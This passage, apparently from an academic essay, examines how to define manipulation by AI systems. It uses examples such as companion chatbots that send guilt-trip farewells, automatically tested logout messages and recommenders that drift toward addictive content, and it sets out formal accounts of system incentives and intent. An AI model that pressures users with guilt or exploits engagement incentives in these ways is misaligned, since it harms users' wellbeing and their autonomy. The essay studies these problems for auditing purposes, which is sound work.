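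Now suppose the chatbot pleads, but the user is unmoved and closes the app. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the chatbot has not manipulated her, because she did not respond in a way that benefited it. Barnhill takes the same view of manipulation between people, calling it "a success term". This fits ordinary language quite well. If you saw through your uncle's guilt trip and went on holiday anyway, you would probably say he tried to manipulate you.

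It would be strange, though, for an auditor to approve a message because one user resisted it. Defenders of effect-based criteria can reply that likely effects matter more than actual ones, and some laws take a similar approach. Tarsney's definition does too, since it only requires that a statement "tend" to lead people astray. A plea that keeps one in three users on the app against their better judgement has that tendency even in the conversations where it fails.

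This reply is good, but it leaves open how strong the tendency has to be, and among whom. A scam email that fools one reader in ten thousand hardly tends to fool people, yet it would be odd to conclude that it isn't manipulative. An auditor could estimate the total expected harm instead of the effect on a typical reader, or test the message on the people it is most likely to work on. Some attempts are so clumsy that they would not work on anyone, so they have no likely effect. If we still want to call them attempted manipulation, it seems we have to refer to what the influencer was trying to do.

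Honest mistakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a chatbot relies on an old timetable and tells a user that her train leaves at 9:40 when it actually leaves at 9:10, and she misses a job interview. With better information she would have gone to the station earlier, so the statement is manipulative on Tarsney's definition. Barnhill's published definition seems to have the same result, since the user had a false belief that worked against her interests. The word "intentionally" in the earlier draft of Barnhill's definition would have excluded the case.

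The requirement of benefit exists for cases like this. The chatbot gains nothing from a missed train, so Kenton and colleagues can classify the message as an error. But an error can also benefit the system. The same chatbot might, again because of an outdated document, tell people that they can only cancel their subscription in January. If training rewarded it for keeping subscribers, the message produces both a false belief and a benefit, so the mistake counts as manipulation. Kenton and colleagues want to pick out influence that the system's objective encourages. That would require showing that the reward explains the message, since the two could coincide by chance.

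Tarsney could accept that the timetable error is manipulation in his sense, because he is proposing a standard for AI systems and says it should cover behaviour we would not call manipulative in a human. A user who misses her interview has the same complaint whatever the cause. But a company would fix an outdated timetable in a different way from a habit of pleading, and a report that calls both manipulation doesn't help the company tell them apart.

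### Helpful tricks and painful truths

The nurse who flirts with the heart patient is a problem for any definition based on welfare, because the patient benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a harder case, in which a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. This seems justified, and it even supports a decision she made freely. But the friend still manipulated her, and it would have been better to find another way.

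On Tarsney's definition, neither the nurse nor the friend manipulates anyone, assuming the patient and the woman would endorse the outcome on informed reflection. This is surprising, because he designed the definition to rule out paternalism. The definition of deception covers some cases like these. A companion app that tells a tired user it is about to shut down for maintenance, to get him to bed, deceives him about the maintenance. But if the app gets him to bed by flirting or sulking, it may not deceive him about anything, and if he would endorse the outcome on informed reflection, neither definition applies.

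Barnhill's "typically" is one way to deal with helpful manipulation. Another is to look at effects on the quality of the decision instead of effects on welfare. The philosopher Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that at least some manipulation involves non-rational influence that makes a person's deliberation worse. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls such damage "process harm" and attributes a high level of it to all deception. The heart patient may have suffered a process harm even though his health improved. This approach handles the nurse's case well, but it gives up much of what made an effect-based criterion attractive, because the auditor now has to know what good deliberation looks like, which process-based accounts failed to settle.

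True but upsetting news is difficult for the opposite reason. A doctor tells a woman that her cancer has come back, and she is miserable for months and cancels a trip she had been looking forward to. She may well be worse off than if the doctor had kept quiet, but nobody would call this manipulation. Definitions that require a faulty mental state correctly exclude this case, because her grief is fitting. Barnhill gives two similar examples. In one, a father makes his daughter feel guilty about a holiday by saying that her parents will be sick with fear, when his real objection is the cost. In the other, he makes her feel guilty about embezzling money by telling her it was wrong, and she gives it back. Only the holiday case is manipulation. Her interests can't explain the difference, since giving back the money probably leaves her worse off than missing a holiday would.

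Tarsney's definition also doesn't count the doctor as manipulative, because a patient who knows about her cancer can make choices closer to those she would endorse with full information. It does count some true statements as manipulative, often rightly. For example, a nervous flyer who is told only about recent crashes would choose differently with more facts. But if the doctor breaks the news so bluntly that patients tend to panic and refuse an operation they would accept after a week of reading, the definition counts that as manipulation too, when it seems more accurate to call the doctor tactless.

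### People who come to endorse the change

Let's return to the woman who now sees her friends once a week. Suppose a year of conversation with her companion has convinced her that friends are tiring, and she says she is happier this way. If an auditor asks whether the app has been good for her, she will say yes.

Semi-ideal conditions may not help, because information does not necessarily undo a change in what she cares about. She could read everything written about loneliness and companion apps, think about it for a month, and still approve. Tarsney's definition does not specify whether to consult her values from before the influence or after it. The choice hardly matters for a single message, but it could determine whether a year of daily conversation counts as manipulation.

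The usual reply is to ask whether the person would have endorsed the change before the influence began. A year ago she would have been horrified to learn that an app would talk her out of her friendships. But this standard also condemns changes we welcome. A teenager who thinks classical music is for old people may be grateful at thirty to the teacher who changed his mind, though at fifteen he would have dreaded becoming someone who likes it. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommenders. People's preferences change all the time, and nobody should want a system that tries to keep them fixed.

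We could instead ask whether the person, before being influenced, would have accepted the method as well as the result. The woman would presumably have refused to let an app weaken her friendships through months of flattery, while the teenager might have agreed to hear a teacher explain a symphony. This test seems better, although a stubborn teenager would refuse both the explanation and its result.

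Perhaps all of these tests should be used to flag possible manipulation rather than to decide whether it occurred. Carroll and colleagues use theirs to flag cases for investigation when people's preferences change very differently from how they would have changed under conditions we trust. They accept that it will sometimes flag harmless changes. To use the test, an auditor has to ask new users what they care about before the app has had time to affect their answers.

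### Judgements of value

An auditor who applies Barnhill's clause must judge what is good for people and which emotions suit which situations. Sometimes this is easy, since hardly anyone benefits from losing a night's sleep because a chatbot pleaded with them. It is much harder to judge whether another hour with a companion chatbot is against the interests of a man who would otherwise speak to nobody all day. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't require a judgment about his interests, but the auditor still has to decide whether his affection for the chatbot is a faulty mental state, and whether the chatbot turning cold is serious enough to put him under pressure.

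Tarsney tries to leave such questions to the users, but the auditor still decides what information is relevant, how much time is adequate and what to do when users disagree. For the farewell message, the auditor would have to decide whether people should read about how the company makes its money, about research on loneliness, or both. Tarsney also estimated that evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and suggested training other AI systems to do most of it.

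Choosing the baseline also involves a value judgment. A plain goodbye seems like the natural choice because we think an app should let people leave when they want to. The company might argue that any friend would say "I'll miss you", and that an auditor should compare the plea with that rather than with a plain goodbye.

The auditor must also weigh benefits to some users against harms to others. Richens and colleagues represent aversion to harm with a number, λ, and subtract λ times the harm from the total utility. Suppose that for every four users, the plea comforts three and keeps the fourth awake for a night, and that each of these effects is worth one unit. Without any special aversion to harm, the plea has a total utility of two units. If λ is more than 2, the company should drop the plea. The auditor cannot determine what λ ought to be from any amount of data on users.

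Some outcomes may be unethical to rank, and Farquhar and colleagues give political beliefs as an example. Suppose a chatbot's users drift towards one party. An auditor can report how far they moved relative to a stated baseline. But if manipulation has to leave people worse off, the auditor must decide which party the users ought to support before saying whether the chatbot manipulated them. Tarsney's definition at least leaves that decision to the users, provided the auditor can find a selection of political information that both parties accept as fair.

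## Must a manipulator intend to manipulate?

If manipulation depends on what the influencer is trying to do, clumsy attempts and honest mistakes are easy to classify, although they are difficult for effect-based criteria. A swindler has tried to manipulate people even if nobody believes his lies, but a railway clerk who reads out last year's timetable by mistake has not.

Jongepier and Klenk note that philosophers almost always portray manipulation as requiring intention. This requirement can be more or less strict. On the general form, manipulators only need to be able to form intentions and act on them. More specific forms require a particular intention, such as making someone feel guilty for no good reason. If software cannot have intentions, even the general form implies that it cannot be a manipulator itself, though it can make a human manipulator more effective.

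### An aim to lead someone astray

The strictest definitions require the manipulator to want the other person's thinking to go wrong. Noggle (1996) defines manipulating people as trying to get them into a faulty mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes a similar definition by Claudia Mills (1995), on which manipulators offer reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their own reasons, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. If you get your brother to quit smoking by falsely telling him that a woman he likes hates the smell, you have manipulated him, even though he had excellent reasons to quit.

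None of these definitions requires malice. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly tries to make people happy. She convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. Noggle's definition counts this as manipulation, despite Amélie's good intentions, because she wants the widow to believe something false.

The main argument for requiring an aim is that it separates manipulation from accidents and sincere errors. Suppose a woman mentions over dinner that her sister has got engaged, and her boyfriend takes this as a hint, feels guilty and proposes. If she was only passing on the news, she has not manipulated him, even though her words and his guilt would have been the same if she had planned it. Nor does a woman manipulate her brother if she sincerely believes bread is poisonous and frightens him off it.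 Similarly, on many accounts of lying, people who say something false that they believe are not lying.

Another argument for requiring intent is that calling someone manipulative is usually a criticism, and it seems unfair to criticise people for effects they neither wanted nor could have expected. Marcia Baron (2014), whom Jongepier and Klenk quote, points out how strange it would be to apologise for manipulating someone by saying "I didn't mean to; I didn't realize I was manipulating you". However, Baron thinks that manipulators need not be aware of their own intentions. On that view, the person apologising may have meant to manipulate without realising it.

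### Recklessness and indifference

Many manipulators don't seem to care whether their targets reason badly, as long as they get what they want. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a husband who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." He wants her to eat, and he doesn't need to change her opinion of his cooking. In another of Klenk's examples, a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, because their anger will put off undecided voters. The opponents' anger is reasonable, so he has not tried to give them a faulty emotion, but he has certainly manipulated them.

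Klenk makes a similar point about a school cafeteria manager who nudges pupils towards healthy food. If the pupils choose the salad because of where it is rather than because it is good for them, Klenk regards this as a side effect. Noggle's defenders could reply that the manager does want to distort the pupils' attention, since that is how the arrangement works. A similar reply seems harder to make about the politician.

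Baron's view requires less than Noggle's: it is enough to want another person to do something and be reckless about how you get them to do it. For example, a man who wants his girlfriend to move in with him might mention the rent they would save, sigh about how empty the flat feels, and bring up an ex who was much less hesitant. He would be equally pleased whether the savings convinced her or guilt or jealousy wore her down. He is reckless because he makes no effort to avoid clouding her judgment, even though he doesn't plan to cloud it.

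Klenk calls manipulation "careless influence". On this view, manipulators choose a method because it works, and don't care whether it *reveals reasons*, meaning that it helps the other person recognise and respond to the reasons they have. Mills had similarly observed that manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Pictures and displays of emotion can also reveal reasons, so emotional appeals are not always manipulative on Klenk's definition. Avoiding manipulation doesn't require much goodwill either. A marketer can put up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine without manipulating anyone, even if the marketer doesn't care what happens to the people who read it.

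Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulation to bullshit, as Harry Frankfurt defined it. A liar must track the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever is useful and doesn't care whether it is true. Klenk sometimes calls this indifference "negligence", which can be misleading because a negligent manipulator in this sense may still plan carefully. Iago plans Othello's ruin in great detail, but Klenk still considers him negligent because he cares about Othello's reasons only as a way to control him.

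We can test for this kind of indifference by asking what the influencer would have done in other circumstances. According to Klenk, a persuader would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed reasons, while a manipulator would have used it anyway. Klenk also requires the method to actually reveal reasons, and counts an influence as manipulation if it fails either condition. Taken literally, this definition would count a maths teacher as a manipulator if their sincere explanation only confused the class. That brings back the problem of honest mistakes, so the question about other circumstances seems the more useful part of the definition.

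Even so, the definition may cover too much. *Rethinking Manipulation* describes a trickster like Donald Trump who discovers that voters are rational and fully informed. He would switch to good arguments because nothing else would work, and *Rethinking Manipulation* suggests that he would still be acting manipulatively. But he seems only to be willing to manipulate the voters, just as someone who would shoplift if there were no cameras has not stolen anything. Gorin's example of James, who uses sound arguments to drive his cousin to suicide, does suggest that good arguments can be manipulative, but James wants his cousin dead, while the politician only wants votes.

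### Joan's gifts

Kate Manne (2014) describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Manne's Joan does not consciously intend this, yet her generosity seems to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

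Those who think manipulation requires conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. But we can also interpret her as having an aim that she does not admit to herself. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* would allow this interpretation, because it holds that manipulative behaviour is intentional but need not be deliberate, and that people need not fully understand what they are doing.

A pattern of behaviour could reveal an aim of this kind. If Joan's presents become more expensive whenever her relatives forget to call, and stop once they start visiting, she probably wants their attention, even if she tells herself otherwise. If she gives just as generously to the relatives who visit every week, perhaps she just likes giving presents. Her relatives could notice either pattern over several years without her admitting anything.

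Children are a more difficult case for strict definitions. A three-year-old who screams in the supermarket because it worked last week probably isn't trying to lead his father's judgment astray. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, points out that Noggle accepts a surprising conclusion about similar cases. Noggle says that children who sulk for attention are not acting manipulatively if they believe they deserve it.

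Some adults manipulate people out of habit. Len Bowers (2003), a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes manipulative behaviour as an integral part of how some patients with personality disorders relate to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that childhood or a disorder may reduce someone's blame, but that it is counterintuitive to claim that children or people with disorders cannot act manipulatively at all. If that is right, the argument from blame is weaker than it looked, since an act can be manipulative even when nobody deserves much criticism for it.

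Klenk's definition handles these cases well. Sulking children want something and do whatever gets it, without needing a scheme. In this respect, a system trained by rewards may be more like a child who has learned that screaming gets sweets than like Iago.

### Whose standards?

In his 1996 definition, Noggle judges whether a mental state is faulty by the influencer's own standards, because he rejects the alternatives. He doubts that objective standards for emotions exist, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. If the standards were those of the person being influenced, influencers who didn't know them could never tell whether they were manipulating anyone. Jason Hanna (2015) argues instead for objective standards, and Barnhill thinks our everyday use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent.

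Werner describes a case in which the verdict depends on whether we judge the influence by the influencer's own standards or by objective ones. A racist school principal speaks with elaborate condescension to a student whose group has been oppressed for generations. He wants her to fear his own group, which he considers superior, and he sincerely believes that this fear is good for her because it reminds her of her place. On Noggle's 1996 definition he is probably not manipulating her, because the fear is appropriate by his own standards, but he is manipulating her if we apply any sensible objective standard, since the fear is unwarranted.

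The case gets worse if the principal also wants to stop the student from thinking clearly. Hanna regards using a tone of voice to do this as a paradigm of manipulation. But if the principal thinks it ideal for her to obey without thinking, his view of what is ideal for her excuses him again. Werner imagines an extreme case, a man called Egon who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. However much Egon lies and plays on people's feelings for his own benefit, he never manipulates anyone by his own standards. The more self-centred someone's view of other people is, the less often Noggle's definition counts them as a manipulator, when we would expect the opposite.

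Werner also argues that the definition counts some innocent behaviour as manipulation. One day, out of professional habit, the principal gives the student respectful and useful advice. He still thinks she would be better off ignorant, so by his own standards he is leading her astray. Noggle's defenders could reply that the principal expects this result but isn't trying to bring it about. That seems right, but it makes the cafeteria manager harder to classify. If merely expected effects don't count, a manager who only wants pupils to eat better may not be manipulating them, even if he knows they will choose salad for a poor reason.

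A further objection is that someone's view may be too implausible to count as a view about another person's good. Werner compares the principal's beliefs to a biography that has David Hume's name on the cover but describes Aretha Franklin's life. At some point we would stop calling it a bad biography of Hume and say that it isn't about him. Similarly, the principal's ideas about what is good for the student may really be about his own wish for power. But we can't decide this without judging how plausible his ideas are, and relying on the influencer's standards was supposed to let us avoid that judgment.

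People who want to avoid manipulating others can face the same difficulty. A devout mother might wonder whether to make her atheist son feel guilty for missing church. Guilt seems fitting if she imagines herself in his place but keeps her own faith, but not if she imagines having all of his beliefs, in which case she is no longer using her own standards. Werner argues that Noggle's definition doesn't specify how she should balance these two perspectives.

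The alternatives have problems too. If the standards are purely objective, you could count as manipulating a friend by encouraging an attitude that both of you, after long and honest reflection, believe to be right. If the standards are those of the person being influenced, you could exploit someone who is far too ready to feel guilty without it counting as manipulation, because your guilt trip would match what they think they ought to feel.

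Noggle later proposed, in 2018, using different standards for different purposes. We would use a person's own standards to decide whether they are guilty of acting manipulatively, but we might use objective standards for policy questions, such as whether healthcare workers should use nudges. Werner worries that "manipulation" would then have two meanings with no systematic connection. Still, the division seems useful for auditing AI systems, because an auditor usually wants to know whether a company should change its chatbot, which is closer to the question about nudges in healthcare than to a question about anyone's guilt.

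### An algorithm that tests interfaces

Many digital products change automatically in response to what users do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries different content, notifications and interface designs and keeps those that increase a target metric, such as purchases or time spent on the platform.

Automated testing could lead to something like manipulation. Suppose a video app tests the message people see when they log off. The software generates twenty versions and shows each to a random group of users. One says "Goodbye", another "Your film has ten minutes left", and a third "Mia is still watching", where Mia is the user's friend. The Mia version keeps people on the app longest, so the software generates twenty variations on it and repeats the test. After a month the message reads "Are you really going to leave Mia watching alone?" Nobody at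 the company wrote this sentence, and perhaps nobody there has read it. If an employee had chosen it deliberately, most of us would call it a guilt trip.

No one in this story has the aim Noggle's definition requires. The engineers wanted longer sessions and had not thought about guilt, and the software only compared numbers. The introduction to *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, summarises a chapter in which Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is best understood as an emergent phenomenon, more like collective action than anything a single person intends.

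One response is to drop the requirement of intention. Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2020) do this for deception by machines. In their view, a technology has deceived people if they end up with false ideas after using it, whether or not it could intend to. As a general definition of manipulation, this has all the difficulties of effect-based criteria, such as counting honest mistakes as manipulation.

Klenk's 2022 chapter offers a more careful version by separating *being manipulated* from *manipulating*. On this account, people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, for example because someone violated their right to honest treatment. If Iago turned out to be a robot, Othello would have the same complaint about how he came to believe that his wife was unfaithful. If a bad dream had caused the belief, his behaviour would not be manipulated. The app's users could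 therefore be manipulated even if neither the software nor the company is a manipulator. But we would first have to show that the message wrongs them, and it is not obvious that people have a right to log off without hearing about Mia.

The opposite response is to keep the requirement and deny that the app manipulates anyone. Sven Nyholm, in his chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, compares this view to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. The view has some appeal, because manipulativeness seems to be a moral vice and we can't hold software morally responsible. But the people behind the app didn't plan a guilt trip either. If manipulation requires a plan, a company could avoid the charge by letting software choose its messages and deliberately not reading them.

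Others allow that technology manipulates in a looser sense. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson (2022) suggest that we might apply the concept to machines as if they could manipulate us, even if they can't literally do so. Nyholm says that technologies can treat people in "manipulation-like" ways. He compares this to a robot that reproduces the facial expressions of an emotion without feeling it. He also thinks that people and machines can manipulate as a team, with the machine sometimes doing most of the manipulating. The app fits this description quite well, since the company chose the goal and the software found the means.

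This way of talking is natural, and we already say that a satnav "thinks" we are in a river. But it leaves open how similar a machine's influence must be to human manipulation, and in what respects. The message about Mia is worded like a guilt trip and has a similar effect, but nobody meant it as one. Whether it is similar enough depends on why we are asking. The lack of intent may hardly matter to someone deciding whether the message should stay.

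If we define manipulation by a lack of care, we can say that the app manipulates people in the full sense. The software keeps whichever message produces the longest sessions, whether or not it gives people a good reason to stay. This is almost exactly the indifference Klenk describes, and we can find it in the selection rule without speculating about a mind.

However, the rule would be just as indifferent to people's reasons if "Your film has ten minutes left" had won. That message is true and gives people a fairly good reason not to leave. If indifference were enough, every interface that a company chose by this kind of testing would be manipulative, including honest ones. A more reasonable test would require both that the software selects messages without regard to people's reasons and that the winning message fails to reveal any. The message about Mia meets both conditions if, say, Mia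 is watching a different film and has no idea who else is online.

Finally, we can trace the manipulation back to the designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that an algorithm might be manipulative because its designers did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways, even if they never intended it to. This view identifies someone who can be held responsible and gives companies a reason to check what their software is doing. Awkwardly, it also implies that if a company tested its app thoroughly and the message about Mia appeared anyway, the app would not be manipulative, even though its users would get the same message as users of a carelessly tested app.

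### What an auditor could look for besides a plan

If manipulation requires an aim to lead people astray, an auditor has to find evidence of that aim, such as an instruction to make users feel guilty. If software cannot manipulate, the auditor has to find evidence that a person had the aim. Nobody at the video app's company had such an aim, so an auditor would find no evidence of one even with access to every company email.

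Recklessness and designers' negligence give an auditor more to check, including whether the company knew that messages of this kind could win, whether anyone read the winning messages, and what happened when users complained. Similarly, a food inspector can fail a restaurant for keeping chicken at room temperature without asking whether the chef wants to make anyone ill. But the auditor needs the company's records to answer these questions, and someone has to decide how much care is enough.

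Indifference, by contrast, can show in how a system behaves. Klenk suggests using causal models to identify manipulation, roughly by testing whether an influencer chooses a method that does not reveal reasons when one that does is available. With the video app, an auditor could read the selection rule or rerun the test with different messages. With a companion chatbot, an auditor could compare users who have a good reason to stay with users who don't. One simulated user might say goodbye after asking for a reminder to finish a job application due at midnight, and another might say goodbye with nothing left to do. If the chatbot sends both the same plea and never mentions the application, the plea probably does not depend on the user's reasons.

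A single conversation would be weak evidence of indifference, since even a considerate friend can forget a deadline. A consistent pattern would be better evidence, but indifference alone is not manipulation. A parrot that has learned to say "Don't go!" is indifferent to your reasons for leaving, but it isn't manipulating you. *Rethinking Manipulation* therefore defines manipulation as indifference combined with striving for effective influence. The video app's software strives in a fairly clear sense, because it selects messages for their effect on session length. It is much less clear what striving would mean for a language model that pleads with a user because characters in novels plead with each other. An auditor applying Klenk's definition would need a way to distinguish the two cases.

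## What would it mean for an AI system to intend an effect?

*System intent* means producing an output because of the effect it will have. The system does not need to be conscious or to want the effect. For example, a video app that keeps whichever farewell message produces the longest sessions sends that message because of its effect on users. A language model could send the same message without system intent, if it pleads with users because it is imitating characters in novels. Most of the difficulty is in defining "because", which researchers have tried to do in several ways.

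### Acting as if

In March 2023, Carroll and colleagues proposed defining a manipulative AI system as one that behaves as if it were deliberately and covertly following an incentive to change someone. The final text of their paper, from October 2023, drops this definition, although the abstract on its web listing still includes it. The final text instead treats incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four axes along which definitions can differ. The phrase "as if", which was central to the earlier definition, appears only in the conclusion, to explain intent.

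The "as if" phrasing avoids claims about minds, but it fits too many cases. Suppose a bug makes a companion app ignore any message containing the word "goodbye", so the chatbot carries on chatting. It acts as if it wanted to keep the user, but nobody would call this intent. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that it is not clear what "as if" means in this phrasing.

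Carroll and colleagues also suggested a narrower account of intent, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes. On this account, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This rules out the bug and other accidents but leaves open when we are right to understand a system in this way.

### Incentives in a causal diagram

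Incentives are easier to define than intentions, because they depend on how developers train a system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect a system's decision, the things it affects and the system's reward. In a diagram for the companion chatbot, arrows might run from its message to the user's guilt, from guilt to staying in the conversation, and from staying to a reward for long sessions. Another arrow might run from staying to how well the user sleeps, with no arrow from sleep to the reward.

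Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* as an incentive to influence something as a means to reward. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only for things on a path from the decision to the reward. In the chatbot's diagram, guilt and staying are on such a path, but sleep is not, even if the user loses an hour of it every time a plea succeeds.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether there is one depends on the numbers. Suppose that training scores a conversation 1 if the user stays and 0 if not. A guilt message keeps the user with probability 0.6 but carries a penalty of 0.2, perhaps because some people complain. A plain goodbye keeps the user with probability 0.1 and carries no penalty. The guilt message therefore scores 0.4 on average, and the goodbye scores 0.1.

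Now imagine that the chatbot sends the guilt message, but the user is only as likely to stay as after a plain goodbye. The average score falls from 0.4 to −0.1. The chatbot's influence on staying makes a difference to its score, so it has an incentive to use that influence. In general, there is an incentive to influence *X* in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

expected value of *U*(with *X* as it would be under decision *d*) ≠ expected value of *U*

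Here *U* is the score, *d* is a possible decision, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing outputs that gets the highest expected score.

Training can give a system an incentive to do something without giving it that aim. In CoinRun, a simple video game that Ward and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the end. It had an incentive to get the coin, but it had learned to run to the end of the level instead.

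A system can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender that can get the maximum score by holding viewers' attention either with the genre they like or with addictive content. Everitt and colleagues' definition covers only what every optimal policy has reason to influence, so it implies that the recommender has no incentive to get viewers addicted. The recommender might still learn the addictive method.

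Developers can sometimes remove an incentive by changing the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the recommender's reward. But this only works if the predictions reflect the user's original preferences. The method also requires a correct causal diagram, and the diagram alone doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

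### The reason for the message

One way to find out why a system did something is to ask what it would have done if the action had not affected the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use this idea to define intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently in that case. They assume that the agent always maximises expected utility, so its probabilities and utilities determine what it would have done.

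Suppose the chatbot's own utilities match the scores above.

| Situation | Score of the guilt message | Score of the plain goodbye | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual one | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.1 | Guilt message |
| The user stays with probability 0.1 after either message | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.1 | Plain goodbye |
| The user stays with probability 0.6 after either message | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.6 | Plain goodbye |

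The chatbot switches to the plain goodbye if the guilt message stops making the user more likely to stay, so keeping the user was its reason for sending the guilt message. The second row matches the informal version of the definition. The formal version uses the third row, where the plain goodbye has the same effect on staying as the guilt message. Both versions lead to the same conclusion in this example.

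A pure imitator pleads because farewell scenes usually include pleading, so it sends the guilt message in all three situations. It does not intend to keep the user from leaving, even if the message has that effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has some odd results. Suppose some viewers fall asleep with a video app running, which greatly increases watch time, but the app's recommender cannot make them fall asleep. Ward and colleagues show that the definition can imply that the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep, because that is the best outcome for it. Their own definition requires the system to believe that it can influence an outcome it intends, and also specifies the occasions on which the system intends that outcome.

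Suppose the chatbot sends the guilt message to 100 users without knowing how each will react. Ten would have stayed after a plain goodbye, 50 stay only because of the guilt message, and 40 leave anyway. If 30 of those 50 were certain to stay whatever the chatbot sent, the plain goodbye would score 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, the same as the guilt message. This is true of any 30 of the 50, but not of any smaller group. Each of the 50 therefore belongs to a group that gives the chatbot its reason to send the guilt message, and Ward and colleagues' definition implies that it intentionally keeps each of them. It does not intentionally keep the ten who would have stayed anyway, although it gets the same reward for each of them.

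These definitions also distinguish means from side effects. Suppose guilt makes people stay. A user who was going to feel guilty anyway would then stay after a plain goodbye, so the chatbot would have no reason to plead. It therefore intends the guilt as a means. Lost sleep is a side effect, because a user who was going to sleep badly anyway would be no more likely to stay after a plain goodbye, and the chatbot would still have a reason to plead.

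But people may stay out of politeness, as many did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. If the chatbot's model of its users reflects this, their guilt is a side effect too. The chatbot would intend to keep them talking without intending to make them feel guilty, so it would perhaps lack the aim to cause a faulty mental state that Noggle's definition of manipulation requires.

The results depend on which variables we choose for the causal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, they intend his death. In the same way, we will conclude that the chatbot intends the user to stay up late if we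 use a single variable for "stays up late talking", but not if we use separate variables for talking and sleep.

They also depend on which alternatives we consider. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. If we compared the guilt message only with a more costly plea that works equally well, we would conclude that the chatbot intended to save costs rather than to keep the user. Comparing the guilt message with the plain goodbye is more informative.

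### A definition based on criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, bases a definition on criminal law, partly so that what developers mean by intent has some chance of matching what a court would decide. On this definition, a system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have chosen a different action.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
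3. By its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or, by its own estimate, other available actions were less likely to cause it.

A system can intend a result that is unlikely or that never happens. Ashton points out that under British law people can be guilty of attempting something impossible, for example if they plant a bomb without realising that undercover police have sold them a fake. A chatbot that pleads with a user who has already closed the app could likewise intend to keep them using it. An intent-based test can therefore cover failed manipulation, which was a problem for effect-based criteria.

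The second part of condition 4 lets us infer an aim from a choice without knowing the system's utilities. Ashton argues that courts do much the same. If someone knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, they can hardly claim they didn't aim to harm anyone.

Taken literally, though, this part of the definition covers too much. A man who has a rotten tooth pulled knows he would have avoided the pain of the extraction by staying at home, so he seems to meet all four conditions for directly intending that pain. An imitator that can predict that its plea will keep the user also seems to meet them, even if it would have sent the plea anyway. It seems better to treat the choice of a more effective message as evidence of an aim than as part of the definition of intent.

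Ashton classifies the dental patient's pain differently, as an example of *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. In the standard example, someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths are not the aim, but English law can still treat them as intended. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton uses the plane example to test Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and an earlier one it builds on. Neither definition counts the deaths as intended, so Ashton suggests an addition to each.

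Oblique intent could matter for companion apps. If the chatbot pleads with someone at two in the morning, that person may be almost certain to lose sleep if the plea works. The plea needn't be certain to work, just as the bomb might fail to go off. The chatbot would obliquely intend the lost sleep only if its own estimates included it, so a system with no information about the time or about sleep would not intend it.

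Ashton also defines intent about future actions, which requires a commitment to act in a certain way if a certain situation arises. Such a commitment is hard to establish in people, because they can change their minds. It may be easier to establish in a model that has stopped learning, because how it responds to each situation is already fixed. So even before a chatbot has met any users, it could have a conditional intention to plead with them. Ashton notes that deploying a system with a conditional intention to commit a crime might already be a criminal attempt.

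### Whose model of the world?

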